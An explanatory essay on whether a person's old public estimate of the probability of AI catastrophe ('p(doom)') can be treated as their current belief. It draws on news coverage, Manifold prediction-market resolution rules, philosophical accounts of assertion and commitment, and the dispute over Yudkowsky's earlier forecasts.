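# Whether a past public probability estimate counts as a person's current belief

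## What does it mean to ask for someone's current p(doom)?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and members of the rationalist community, an online circle interested in reasoning and AI risk. It spread more widely in 2023, and interviewers now ask executives, scientists and officials for their p(doom). The answers appear in articles and lists that people may read years later. Some forecasting sites also ask users to predict what a particular person's number is or will be. Whoever settles such a question has to decide whether an old estimate still reflects what the person believes.

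In September 2026, old and new probability estimates appeared side by side in news coverage. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed and added a probability, which Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and reporters cited better-known people alongside Hubinger. Later that week, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, "has estimated" a 10–20% chance of extinction, that Elon Musk "has put the risk as high as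 20%", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken "last year" of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Only Amodei's figure came with even a rough date. He gave it on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). A different Amodei figure, 10–25%, also appeared that week in Scribner's Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). That figure is older, since Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported it on 16 June 2025, already without a date, next to the same undated 20% for Musk. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection by the campaign group ControlAI, dates two Musk statements of that size to February and March 2025. Hinton's number is recent, as Scribner links it to a CNN interview of 12 August 2026.

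| Person | Number | Latest date established for it | Age on 9 September 2026 | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | 8 September 2026 | 1 day | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Hinton | 10–20% | 12 August 2026 | 4 weeks | human extinction, in Axios' wording; no horizon |
| Amodei | 25% | 17 September 2025 | 51 weeks | things go "really, really badly"; no horizon |
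| Musk | 10–20% | March 2025 | about 18 months | robots annihilate humanity within 5 to 10 years |

"Has estimated" and "has put" could equally describe a remark from last month or one from the year before, so a reader of the September coverage could not tell that Hinton had repeated the number within the month while Musk's was a year and a half old.

### Credences and forecasting questions

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow would think it fair to stake $1 for the chance of winning $9 if it rains. A p(doom) is a person's statement of their credence, and it may be inaccurate. An observer could test a stated credence in rain by offering the bet. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so an observer has little evidence of a person's credence in doom besides what the person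 says.

People answer a forecasting question with probabilities, or with money on a prediction market, before anyone knows the outcome. Its resolution is the official decision that settles the question and determines the forecasters' scores or the bettors' payouts. The resolution criteria are the written rules for what settles the question and how, and the resolver is the person or team who applies them.

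These habits owe much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed that expert predictions were often too vague to hold the expert to account. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes Tetlock's remedy, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. A question about somebody's p(doom) can be resolved before any such catastrophe, because it concerns only the number. But if the question is about what a person believes, it lacks the objective measure that Tetlock's remedy requires, since nobody can observe a belief directly.

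### What was said, what was believed, what is believed now

"What is Amodei's p(doom)?" sounds like one question. It can mean any of these:

- What number did the person state?
- What credence did the person have on the day of the statement?
- What credence does the person have today?

A recording or a post normally answers the first question, if the resolver checks it. Retellings quickly become inaccurate. Hubinger wrote "I personally think". The next day, in a broadcast carried by the public television station TPT, a reporter gave the message as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which made one scientist's estimate sound like a company's. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), credited the figure to Coxon. Both errors appeared within three days of the post, even though the original was easy to check.

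Treating a public estimate as the speaker's actual credence assumes that the speaker was sincere, and people close to the subject dispute that assumption from opposite sides. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, public numbers are too low. Axios mentions critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them, which would make public numbers too high. Neither charge comes with evidence about any one person's number, so a resolver can't use either to adjust an estimate. But a resolver who relies on a transcript is still assuming sincerity, because the transcript can't establish it.

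A sincere speaker's credence may also be less precise than the number they give. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In October 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dismissed the 10–20% figure as "not grounded on science", Hinton answered in the *Guardian*. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton said the figure was meant to point to a serious risk and was not a specific prediction. But in a BBC interview on 9 September, reported by 凤凰网, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. This suggests that he has a credence that firmly excludes very low values but is otherwise imprecise. A threshold question, which asks whether an estimate lies above or below a given number, requires more precision. If the threshold is 15%,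 Hinton's 10–20% falls on both sides of it, as does Musk's answer to Senator Ted Cruz in March 2025, "20% likely, maybe 10%".

The step from past credence to present credence needs a further assumption, that the person has not changed their mind. In symbols, suppose that a person states the number *s* on day *t*, and that the question closes on a later day *T*. The resolver has *s* and wants the credence on day *T*:

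*s* → credence on day *t* → credence on day *T*

Inferring someone's current p(doom) from a past public estimate takes two steps. The first, from the statement to what the person believed when they made it, depends on the estimate being sincere and precise. The second, from that belief to their current one, depends on the belief having persisted. If the person later reaffirms the estimate, the second step covers less time, but the resolver still has to infer a belief from a statement. This is true even if the person makes the statement on the day the question closes.

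Usually the resolver has only *s* and its date, and any other evidence tends to be about the world rather than the person. For example, Axios pointed out that the circumstances behind the older estimates had changed a great deal within a year, as AI systems became much more autonomous and much better at hacking and at speeding up AI research. That is a fair reason to suspect that a number from early 2025 is out of date, but the resolver can't infer from these changes what the new number is, or even whether it is higher or lower. One person may take the year's news as confirming a fear, while another may be relieved that nothing worse has happened.

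### Why two numbers from one person may not compare

If the resolver finds two statements by the same person, a year apart, the person may have been answering a different question each time, so comparing the numbers may not show whether their view changed. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), an essay that urges people to drop the term, starts from this ambiguity. Isaac King lists several things the phrase can refer to: the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance of death soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), and the chance of death soon after the arrival of superintelligence, which would far exceed people. King estimates that there are about ten more. King writes that these "could have wildly different probabilities" and that people who do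 not say which one they mean end up talking past each other.

Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others, as Scribner notes, include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. A reader's comment under King's essay shows how much this can distort a comparison. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely push humanity out of power without killing anyone. Alice counts that as doom and reports 90%, while Bob does not and reports 5%, so they appear to be 85 points apart even though they agree about the future. Similarly, someone who used Alice's definition in one interview and Bob's in the next would seem to have changed their mind dramatically, even if their expectations had stayed the same.

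Amodei's 25% has a milder form of this problem. Asked on stage about p(doom), which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said "I really hate that term" and instead gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Because the two add up to 100%, the 25%, taken literally, has to cover every outcome that falls short of very good. Amodei's credence in extinction could therefore be well below 25%, and we cannot tell from his answer how far below. Yet a few months earlier, Axios had described numbers in this range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species".

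Hinton's estimates can mislead because he gave the same number for two different events. In December 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades, as Milmo (2024) reported in *AI 'godfather' shortens odds on tech wiping out humanity within decades*. By April 2025, in an interview that Fortune covered, he was giving 10–20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over". Neither probability limits the other, because a takeover might leave people alive, and AI might help someone kill everyone without any takeover. A list with the entry "Hinton, 10–20%" would read the same on both dates, even though the event had changed.

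A probability means little without a **horizon**, the period it covers. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 2024 figure of 10–20% over thirty years would come to only about 3.5–7% over ten. Reading it as a ten-year estimate would therefore roughly triple the ten-year risk. The real risk may not be spread evenly, though, and Hinton now seems to expect it early. In the September 2026 BBC interview, he said that the danger might arrive within ten years or less. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to cover the whole indefinite future.

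The end date of a relative time horizon also depends on when the statement is made. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. If Hubinger repeats the sentence word for word in 2028, it will run to 2038, and the same ">10%" will cover a different period. Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, falls around 2030. Axios opened its report by saying the researchers warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade", which fits Coxon's post but not Hubinger's number.

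**Whether the number assumes that someone builds advanced AI.** Hubinger's does not. As ZMINA relayed from the BBC in *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about AI that might soon improve itself. The ">10%" therefore already allows for the possibility that nobody builds such a system in time. Other people answer on the assumption that the system exists. If the danger comes only from superintelligence, the two kinds of number are related like this:

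P(doom by 2036) = P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(doom by 2036, given superintelligence by 2036)

A researcher might think there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a 30% chance of doom if it comes, which gives an unconditional probability of 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. That researcher could say "30%" on one podcast and "12%" on another in the same week without contradiction. If faster progress then raises the 40% to 80%, the unconditional probability doubles to 24%, even though the researcher still thinks superintelligence would be just as dangerous. Whether the researcher's p(doom) has changed depends on which probability the question was about.

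King also distinguishes a person's "inside view" from their ultimate probability. The inside view is the estimate they reach from their own arguments, while the ultimate probability also accounts for the chance that those arguments are wrong and for what other informed people think. A researcher whose own arguments lead to 50% might settle on 20% because colleagues they respect say 5%. If an interviewer asked for their p(doom), they could honestly answer either 50% or 20%.

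King advises people to describe exactly which class of events they are talking about. Some forecasts already do this by naming a measurable event and a date. Harford reports on a project in which AI systems estimate that AI has a less than 0.5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2030 and a less than 5% chance by 2050. King's advice helps people who are about to state a number, but it can't clarify what someone meant in a 2024 interview, and a resolver often has only a remark like that to work from.

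### A question that closes today

Suppose a market on whether a certain researcher's p(doom) is above 15% closes today. The researcher's last known number is 20%, given on a podcast two years ago when the host asked for "your p(doom)." Neither of them said what counted as doom or by when. Since then the researcher has published papers, changed jobs and given talks, but has not repeated, revised or retracted the number. The resolver can easily confirm the 20%, but settling the market as "yes" means treating a two-year-old remark as a present belief. Settling it as "no" would require some sign that the number has fallen, and there is none. Canceling it returns the stakes but denies a payout to traders who may have been right. The resolver therefore has to rely on whatever the market's rules specify about old statements.

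## How do existing forecasting questions treat an old estimate?

Manifold is a website where anyone can open a prediction market and other users bet on it with a play currency called mana. Several of its markets concern the p(doom) of a named person, or of a group such as AI researchers. A market's creator writes the resolution criteria and normally resolves the market. If the creator disappears, moderators can step in. If the criteria are ambiguous, then under Manifold's guidance they may choose an interpretation only when three out of three moderators agree on it. Otherwise they resolve the market N/A ("not applicable"), which cancels the bets and returns everyone's mana.

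Creators deal with old estimates in three basic ways:

- Under a last-statement rule, the latest known estimate counts, however old it is.
- Under a time-limit rule, an estimate counts only if the person gave it within a set period, such as the past year.
- Under a new-statement rule, an estimate counts only if the person gave it after the question opened.

Real markets often mix these, and some creators seem not to have noticed which one they were writing.

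### Waiting for the next number

In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told the programme *Background Briefing* that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a figure he had built from rough guesses about separate steps. Manifold's *P(Doom)* market on Bengio starts from that interview but resolves to the next p(doom) he states in public. A reaffirmation of the 20% estimate would settle the market just as a revision would.

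The creator also decided that a vague answer settles the market at the midpoint of its range if the range is 15 percentage points or less, and does not settle it if the range is wider. If Bengio gave Hinton's answer of 10–20%, it would count as 15%. Amodei's older 10–25% is exactly 15 points wide, so it would count as 17.5%, though Amodei never gave that number. Hubinger's ">10%" would not count, because it runs from 10% to 100%.

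The creator left "doom" undefined and accepts whatever Bengio means by it when he next gives a number. If a later interviewer asks him only about extinction and he says 10%, the market resolves to 10%, even though that number may not be comparable to the 20% from 2023.

If Bengio dies without giving another number, the market resolves to 20%, his last stated estimate. It uses an old statement only in this case, when he can no longer make a new one. Manifold's *P(Doom)* market on Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, has almost the same wording but resolves N/A if he dies first. The creator didn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that Bengio had stated a number and Shear had not. In June 2023 Shear had said only that his p(doom) could be as high as 50%, which is compatible with a credence of 5% as well as 50%. Even if the creator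 had read this as a range from 0 to 50%, it would have been far wider than the 15-point limit allows.

Neither market has a rule for someone who stays alive but never gives a number. On Manifold, a closing date only stops trading, and the creator may resolve the market years later. The Bengio market was still unresolved in September 2025, more than two years after the interview. The bets at that point implied an expected answer of 40%, twice the old figure, but only ten people had traded, so this is weak evidence about Bengio.

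A new-statement rule is useful because it makes the question depend on an event that anyone can check. The resolver only has to find out whether there is a recording of Bengio giving a number after the market opened, and doesn't have to guess what he thought in the meantime.

Some creators ask only whether a person will claim, announce or admit something. Ihor Kendiukhov opened two markets on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure, or more than 90% sure, that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. Another market, listed among the related questions on Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers*, is about whether the alignment researcher Paul Christiano will publicly announce, within five years, an increase of more than 10% in his p(doom) given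 AGI before 2100. That market's title alone doesn't make clear whether a rise from 20% to 23% would be enough, or whether Christiano would have to go above 30%.

Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* has the most elaborate rules of this kind. Traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will then admit to having been wrong. Within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated, he must publicly and explicitly refer to his earlier predictions and make clear that he now thinks they were incorrect. A sarcastic or partial admission isn't enough. The market would resolve No if Yudkowsky changed his mind but told nobody, so a No would be poor evidence that he still held the old view, although a reader who saw only the title and the result might well take it that way.

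People can also talk about AI risk constantly without giving a number. Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of giving such numbers. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up AI timelines at parties, and that they then invented p(doom) and swapped that instead. A market that depends on his next p(doom) could stay open for years even if he publishes his opinions every week.

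In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* would resolve Yes if Yudkowsky believed that the team had succeeded. It didn't require a particular statement from him, and its creator was prepared to wait past the 2027 deadline until his belief was clear. After OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the creator resolved the market No on the evidence of a retweet. The creator had wanted to hear from Yudkowsky directly, but felt comfortable interpreting the retweet and invited him to object. That was reasonable for a yes-or-no question with an obvious answer, but a retweet would be little help in deciding whether somebody's p(doom) was 12% or 18%.

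A rule that counts only new statements also needs an explicit start date, because phrasing the question in the future tense doesn't set one. Manifold's *Which famous people will name AI as an existential threat before 2026?* opened after Pope Francis called for an AI treaty in December 2023. A trader pointed out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted a warning about extinction from AI in a speech a few months earlier. The creator accepted the speech and resolved her entry Yes. Traders who had read "will name" as covering only future statements lost mana.

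Even when a question's creator wants only new information, people can disagree about which date makes it new. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), traders bet on whether the median respondent in the "next" Expert Survey on Progress in AI would give such outcomes more than 5%. Researchers answered one round of this survey in 2023, and its results came out in January 2024. The median was exactly 5%, which would have meant No. One trader repeatedly bet on No, expecting that round to count, and asked about it six days before the market was due to close. The creator replied that the market would resolve by the 2024 round, because the question dated from 2024, and extended the deadline. The results of that round were still unpublished in March 2026. People can give their answers months or years before the results are published, so a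 rule that counts "new" estimates has to specify whether it means the statement date or the publication date.

### Requiring a recent number

Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals* is about the probability of doom that ten well-known people will give when Manifold's traders expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) in less than a year. The ten include Bengio, Hinton, Yudkowsky, Amodei and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. This condition is met when a market with at least 50 traders puts the chance of ASI before a deadline less than a year away above 50% and has done so for most of the past month. Doom means that misaligned ASI wipes out humanity.

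The question's creator would "ideally" use something each person has said in public within the past year. Statements without a number can be converted to one, with 99% for someone who thinks we are practically guaranteed to die, 50% for a "tossup", 10% for a small but significant risk and 1% for a negligible one. The creator may also contact the person and ask. If the creator cannot get a p(doom) because the person has died or refuses to answer, the entry for that person may resolve N/A.

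The conversion table makes it more likely that a recent statement will be available, since people describe their fears in words far more often than in percentages. But it also applies the creator's numbers to other people's words. "Small but significant" could mean 2% to one speaker and 20% to another, and a question with a 15% threshold would resolve differently for each. Asking the person is a better solution because, if they reply, their answer is current and uses the market's own definition of doom.

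The word "ideally", though, makes the one-year limit a preference. If Hinton's latest number were fourteen months old, the creator could accept it, write to him, or perhaps cancel his entry. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of latitude leads traders to bet on how the resolver will behave, so the price carries information about the resolver and much less about the world. One reply to the essay points out that precise rules can fail too. Traders on the real-money site Kalshi had bet on whether the US government would forgive student debt, under rules that required an executive order or a law. When the government announced debt relief by another route, people who had been right about the relief lost money. A strict one-year limit could likewise count against someone who correctly judged what Hinton thinks, if his last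 interview was a week too old.

Under a strict one-year rule, Amodei's 25% estimate would still have counted on 9 September 2026 but not ten days later, even if his view had not changed. Any fixed limit has such an abrupt cutoff, and a question's creator can only choose when it falls.

Still, if the aim is a current answer, a time limit has an advantage over the other two rules. With a one-year limit, the resolver never has to assume that a belief lasted longer than a year. A last-statement rule allows an estimate of any age, and a new-statement rule allows one nearly as old as the question. For example, under a new-statement rule, a remark from February 2024 may settle a question that opened in January 2024 and closes in December 2026.

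When a question is about a group, someone can always run another survey. Manifold's *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* was to count only surveys from that year and resolve N/A if there were none, though its creator mentioned possibly surveying people at a conference to avoid this. The creator later did so at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and got 21 answers with a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. In January 2026 the creator planned to use the mean unless other surveys turned up within a few weeks. The time limit usefully led to new evidence, but 21 people is a very small sample, and choosing the mean over the median nearly doubled the result.

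Resolvers have the most direct access to a current credence when it is their own. In Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, one entry resolves to the creator's own p(doom) at the end of the year. The creator put it at 25% on 27 December 2025, but only to inform traders, and will report a new number at resolution. The creator of Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?* made a similar promise after starting 2024 at about 98%. On 3 January 2024, the creator edited the definition of doom to exclude futures in which humans die but other beings live long and enjoyable lives. Some months later, the creator reported being more confident than before that humanity would lose control to AI, but said that doom had gone down "for the purpose of this market". Scenarios such as an AI selling humanity to benevolent aliens now seemed likelier, and they didn't count as doom. A resolver who can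 report their own belief directly therefore still needs the definition to stay fixed.

Nobody else can check these answers. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* excludes a market from the company's competitive leagues if only the creator or close friends can know the outcome, unless the creator does not trade in it, gives friends no inside advantage and can provide concrete evidence. For a belief, it is hard to think of any such evidence apart from a statement.

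### Taking the latest number, however old

A last-statement rule requires the least work from everyone involved. The person doesn't have to speak again, and the resolver only has to find their most recent estimate. If the person has ever given a usable number, the question gets a definite answer, and traders who predicted it correctly get paid. Someone compiling the views of a hundred AI researchers could apply this rule to all of them in a few days, while a one-year limit on the age of estimates might leave most of the entries blank.

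The clearest example on Manifold, *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, is about a group. It resolves according to the most recent survey at a major AI conference as of June 2025. The creator started from a 2022 survey that put the median at about 5%. The rule doesn't limit the survey's age, so a survey several years old could have determined the answer in 2025.

It also sets no minimum standard for the survey. One commenter described an informal poll of 58 people in an AI safety channel at NeurIPS 2023, another large machine learning conference, and calculated a p(doom) of 32% from it. The commenter explained that this was too high because the people in the channel worked on safety and had chosen to answer, and because the poll offered only broad ranges. About half had picked 0–20%, which the calculation treated as 10% even though many of them probably meant something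 close to zero. But the poll was more recent than the 2022 survey, so a resolver who looked only at dates might have preferred it. The same can happen with one person's estimates. If a scientist publishes a careful estimate of 8% and a year later says "oh, maybe 20%" on a podcast, a resolver who looks only at dates would use the 20%.

A definite answer also depends on the creator being willing to give one. In February 2026, eight months after the cutoff, the market still showed no resolution.

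Old estimates also create a problem for forecasters. If a person has already said 20%, a market on whether their latest number is above 15% is almost decided when it opens. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the person will say anything new before it closes, so a high price may reflect traders' expectation that they won't.

### The same silence under each rule

Suppose a researcher says in July 2023 that her p(doom) is 20%, then says nothing more about it through the end of 2026. On 1 January 2026, someone opens a question on whether her p(doom) is above 15%. When the question closes on 31 December 2026, her estimate is about three years and five months old.

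Under a last-statement rule, her 20% estimate counts and the question resolves Yes. Under a one-year time limit, the estimate doesn't count, so the resolver has no estimate to use, and the question resolves N/A if the rules follow the ten-person market. Under a new-statement rule like the one in the speech-act markets, the question resolves No because she didn't state a number above 15% after 1 January 2026.

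The rules also affect what a forecaster should have predicted in January. A trader might have thought there was a 30% chance that the person would give one new number during the year and, if she gave one, a 60% chance that it would be above 15%.

| Rule | Result if she stays silent | Trader's probability of Yes in January |
|---|---|---|
| Last-statement | Yes | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% |
| Time-limit, one year | N/A | 60%, given that the question resolves Yes or No |
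| New-statement | No | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% |

The trader has the same opinion of the researcher in every row, but the 70% chance of silence adds to the probability of Yes in the first row and of No in the last. With the time limit, silence cancels the bets, so the trader needs to consider only what the researcher would say if she spoke. The 60% is therefore the closest of the three to a forecast of the researcher's opinion. It may still mislead, because people who volunteer a new number may be the ones who have changed their minds.

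Because this question opened exactly a year before it closed, the time limit and the new-statement rule admit the same statements and differ only in the result if she says nothing. If the question had opened in October 2026, a remark from June would have counted under the time limit but not under the new-statement rule. If the creator had asked for her next number, as in the Bengio market, there would be no answer at the end of December, and the creator would have to keep waiting or cancel. If she had told an interviewer in November that she was "still at 20%", the question would have resolved Yes under all three rules.

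## Does an unwithdrawn statement still express its author's belief?

Under a last-statement rule, a person who gave a probability estimate in July 2023 and has been silent since still counts as holding it. People often reason this way. If a colleague tells you in spring that she is moving to Lisbon and never mentions it again, you can fairly ask her in autumn how the move is going, and she owes you an explanation if she has dropped the plan. But you can't tell from her silence whether she still wants to go. Philosophers would say her announcement created a commitment, which is different from a belief.

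On a common view, a belief is a disposition, or lasting tendency, to act, reason and answer questions in certain ways, so someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey extended this idea to degrees of belief, or credences, which he measured by the bets and other risks a person would accept. A credence in this sense can last for years without the person thinking about it, but it can also fade without anyone noticing.

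A commitment is a responsibility that a person takes on by asserting something to others. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin worked out rules for formal debates in which each debater has a "commitment store", a running list of the claims they have made. An assertion stays on the list until the debater takes it back. Hamblin was clear that the store need not match what the debater believes, since people sometimes assert things they don't believe and still have to answer for them.

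Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, described all conversation in similar terms in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, each participant keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. A speaker who asserts a claim permits others to rely on it and agrees to defend it if they object. The speaker is also committed to whatever follows from the claim. For example, someone who gives a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050 is committed to a chance of at least 20% by 2060, even if they have never thought about 2060.

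Retracting an assertion cancels the commitment the speaker made by asserting it. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), the philosopher John MacFarlane points out that a speaker can do this without admitting that the assertion was improper when they made it. Suppose Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George replies that he has just seen Joe down the hall. Sally should now take back what she said, although it was sensible given what she knew. Similarly, a scientist could withdraw a 20% estimate from 2023 because of what happened in 2025, without having made any mistake in 2023.

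People probably don't have to withdraw a probability estimate when they stop holding it, so an unwithdrawn estimate is weaker evidence of current belief than it would be if they reliably did. Someone who says "There is a 20% chance of doom" is making a claim about the world, and she has something to take back if she comes to disagree with it. "My p(doom) is 20%" describes her credence on a particular day. If it later falls to 5%, she has nothing to retract, because it was still 20% on that day. Most public estimates are somewhere between the two, like Hubinger's "I personally think it is >10%".

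There is also no custom of withdrawing public probability estimates. Journals have a procedure for retracting papers, and readers expect them to use it, but nobody expects a podcast guest to announce two years later that their estimate is out of date. If people who have changed their minds are as likely to stay silent as people who haven't, silence is not evidence of whether someone still believes their estimate.

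The idea of a commitment does justify holding people to what they said. An interviewer can remind Musk of the 20% he gave in March 2025, ask whether he stands by it, and reasonably expect him to defend, revise or withdraw it. A resolver would also learn more from any of those answers than from his silence. But people are obliged to answer only for their own claims. A week after Hubinger's post, Shendruk restated its "within the next decade" as "by 2030" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). Hubinger has no duty to defend a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, because he never gave that estimate.

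### A number made up when someone asks

The person may never have had a definite number in mind, though we have assumed so far that they had one and either kept or changed it. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In the CNN interview that Scribner cites, Hinton similarly said that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". An interview guest asked for a p(doom) may feel only a vague dread and say "20%" because it is a round number that sounds about right. On another day, the same dread might have led them to say 10% or 30%.

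The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people don't have ready-made answers to survey questions. They form an answer from whatever considerations come to mind, so it depends partly on what they have just read or heard. If p(doom) works like this, a guest who has just spent an hour discussing AI disasters may give a higher number than they would have given before the discussion. There may also be no exact number for a resolver to find when nobody is asking for one.

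In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that he had avoided turning his feelings about when AGI will arrive into probabilities, for fear that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". The worry applies equally to p(doom). A person may have a detailed sense of how things are likely to go that they can only partly put into words, and a percentage might represent it badly.

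In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the numbers for a different reason. They argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested model of how the event would happen, as astronomers have for asteroid strikes. Nobody has either for extinction by AI, so estimates of it rest on personal judgment. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make "their hunches more credible than yours".

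This is an argument against using p(doom) to predict the future or to set policy. Even if it is correct, it doesn't affect whether a number describes what someone believes, since people can hold poorly supported beliefs for decades. Shendruk dismisses the idea of repeating a 2022 survey of expert forecasts because "A fresher hunch is still just a hunch." That's a fair reply to someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is, but a fresh hunch from Musk would be very useful to anyone who has to report what he believes today.

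The idea that people make up the number on the spot is a more serious problem for a resolver, because it concerns the person's mind rather than the forecast. The best reply is that a rough expectation can last even if the exact number doesn't. In his own essay, for example, Yudkowsky declines to give probabilities but concedes that people could infer from how he acts that he expects AGI, more likely than not, "well before 2050". His conduct showed roughly what he expected, although he hadn't worked out a probability for any particular year.

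Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is another example. According to Scribner, LeCun thinks any p(doom) is a wild guess but also considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He could keep that opinion for decades without ever having a percentage in mind. Hinton could keep firmly rejecting 1% in the same way.

How far an old number can be trusted then depends on the question. Imagine a researcher whose attitude to AI risk never changes, but whose answer on any given day is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%. In 2023 she happened to say 20%. This is what she would say if someone asked her again today:

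| Threshold question | Chance that today's answer is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Above 5%? | 100% |
| Above 15%? | 75% |
| Above 25%? | 25% |
| Above 50%? | 0% |

A resolver who relied on her old 20% estimate would always get the first and last questions right, but would get each of the middle two wrong a quarter of the time, even though she hasn't changed her mind. The range from 10% to 30% is invented, and only surveys that ask the same people more than once can measure the real one. But unless the range is very narrow, a resolver can be much more confident that she still takes the risk seriously than that her number is still above 15%.

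### The dispute over Yudkowsky's old predictions

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and could at best "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, worried that readers were adopting this view because of who held it. That June, Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. The evidence was a list of his older views, which Garfinkel openly called "cherry-picked":

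- Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) by 2010, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world.
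- By the early 2010s he had a credence in doom of around 50%, as he later recalled. Garfinkel thought the arguments available at the time were too full of gaps to support it.
- In the mid-2010s he leaned on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from the mathematics of rational choice.

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with this record.

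Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that citing the 1999 essay was like digging up somebody's schoolwork. He pointed to Yudkowsky's website, where Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says he does not share that person's opinions. In Hamblin's terms, Yudkowsky had removed his statements through 2001 from his commitment store. Habryka added that the 2001 forecast came with the words "only a guess".

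Yudkowsky had already defended himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Writing about "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, he argued that it was unreasonable to hold a 19-year-old in 1999 to forecasting standards that hardly anyone followed yet. He also gave his younger self credit for being wrong plainly enough to notice.

On the later examples, Habryka said instead that he and Yudkowsky both still believed the arguments. He argued that a critic could call them mistaken but couldn't also blame Yudkowsky for not retracting them, since people should only retract what they no longer believe. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, questioned whether the nanotechnology essay had predicted extinction. Its phrase "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" might have meant just that someone was sure to misuse the technology. Bensinger did accept the 2010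 date as fair evidence that Yudkowsky expected technologies too early.

Garfinkel replied that the post had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice. Garfinkel argued that a schoolboy's borrowed opinion about nuclear power is unlike a belief that leads someone to found an organization and spend years on it. The reply also argued that the 1999 belief closely resembled the current one, because in both cases Yudkowsky thought a new technology was about to kill everyone, and that old forecasts are often the most informative, because enough time has passed to see how they turned out.

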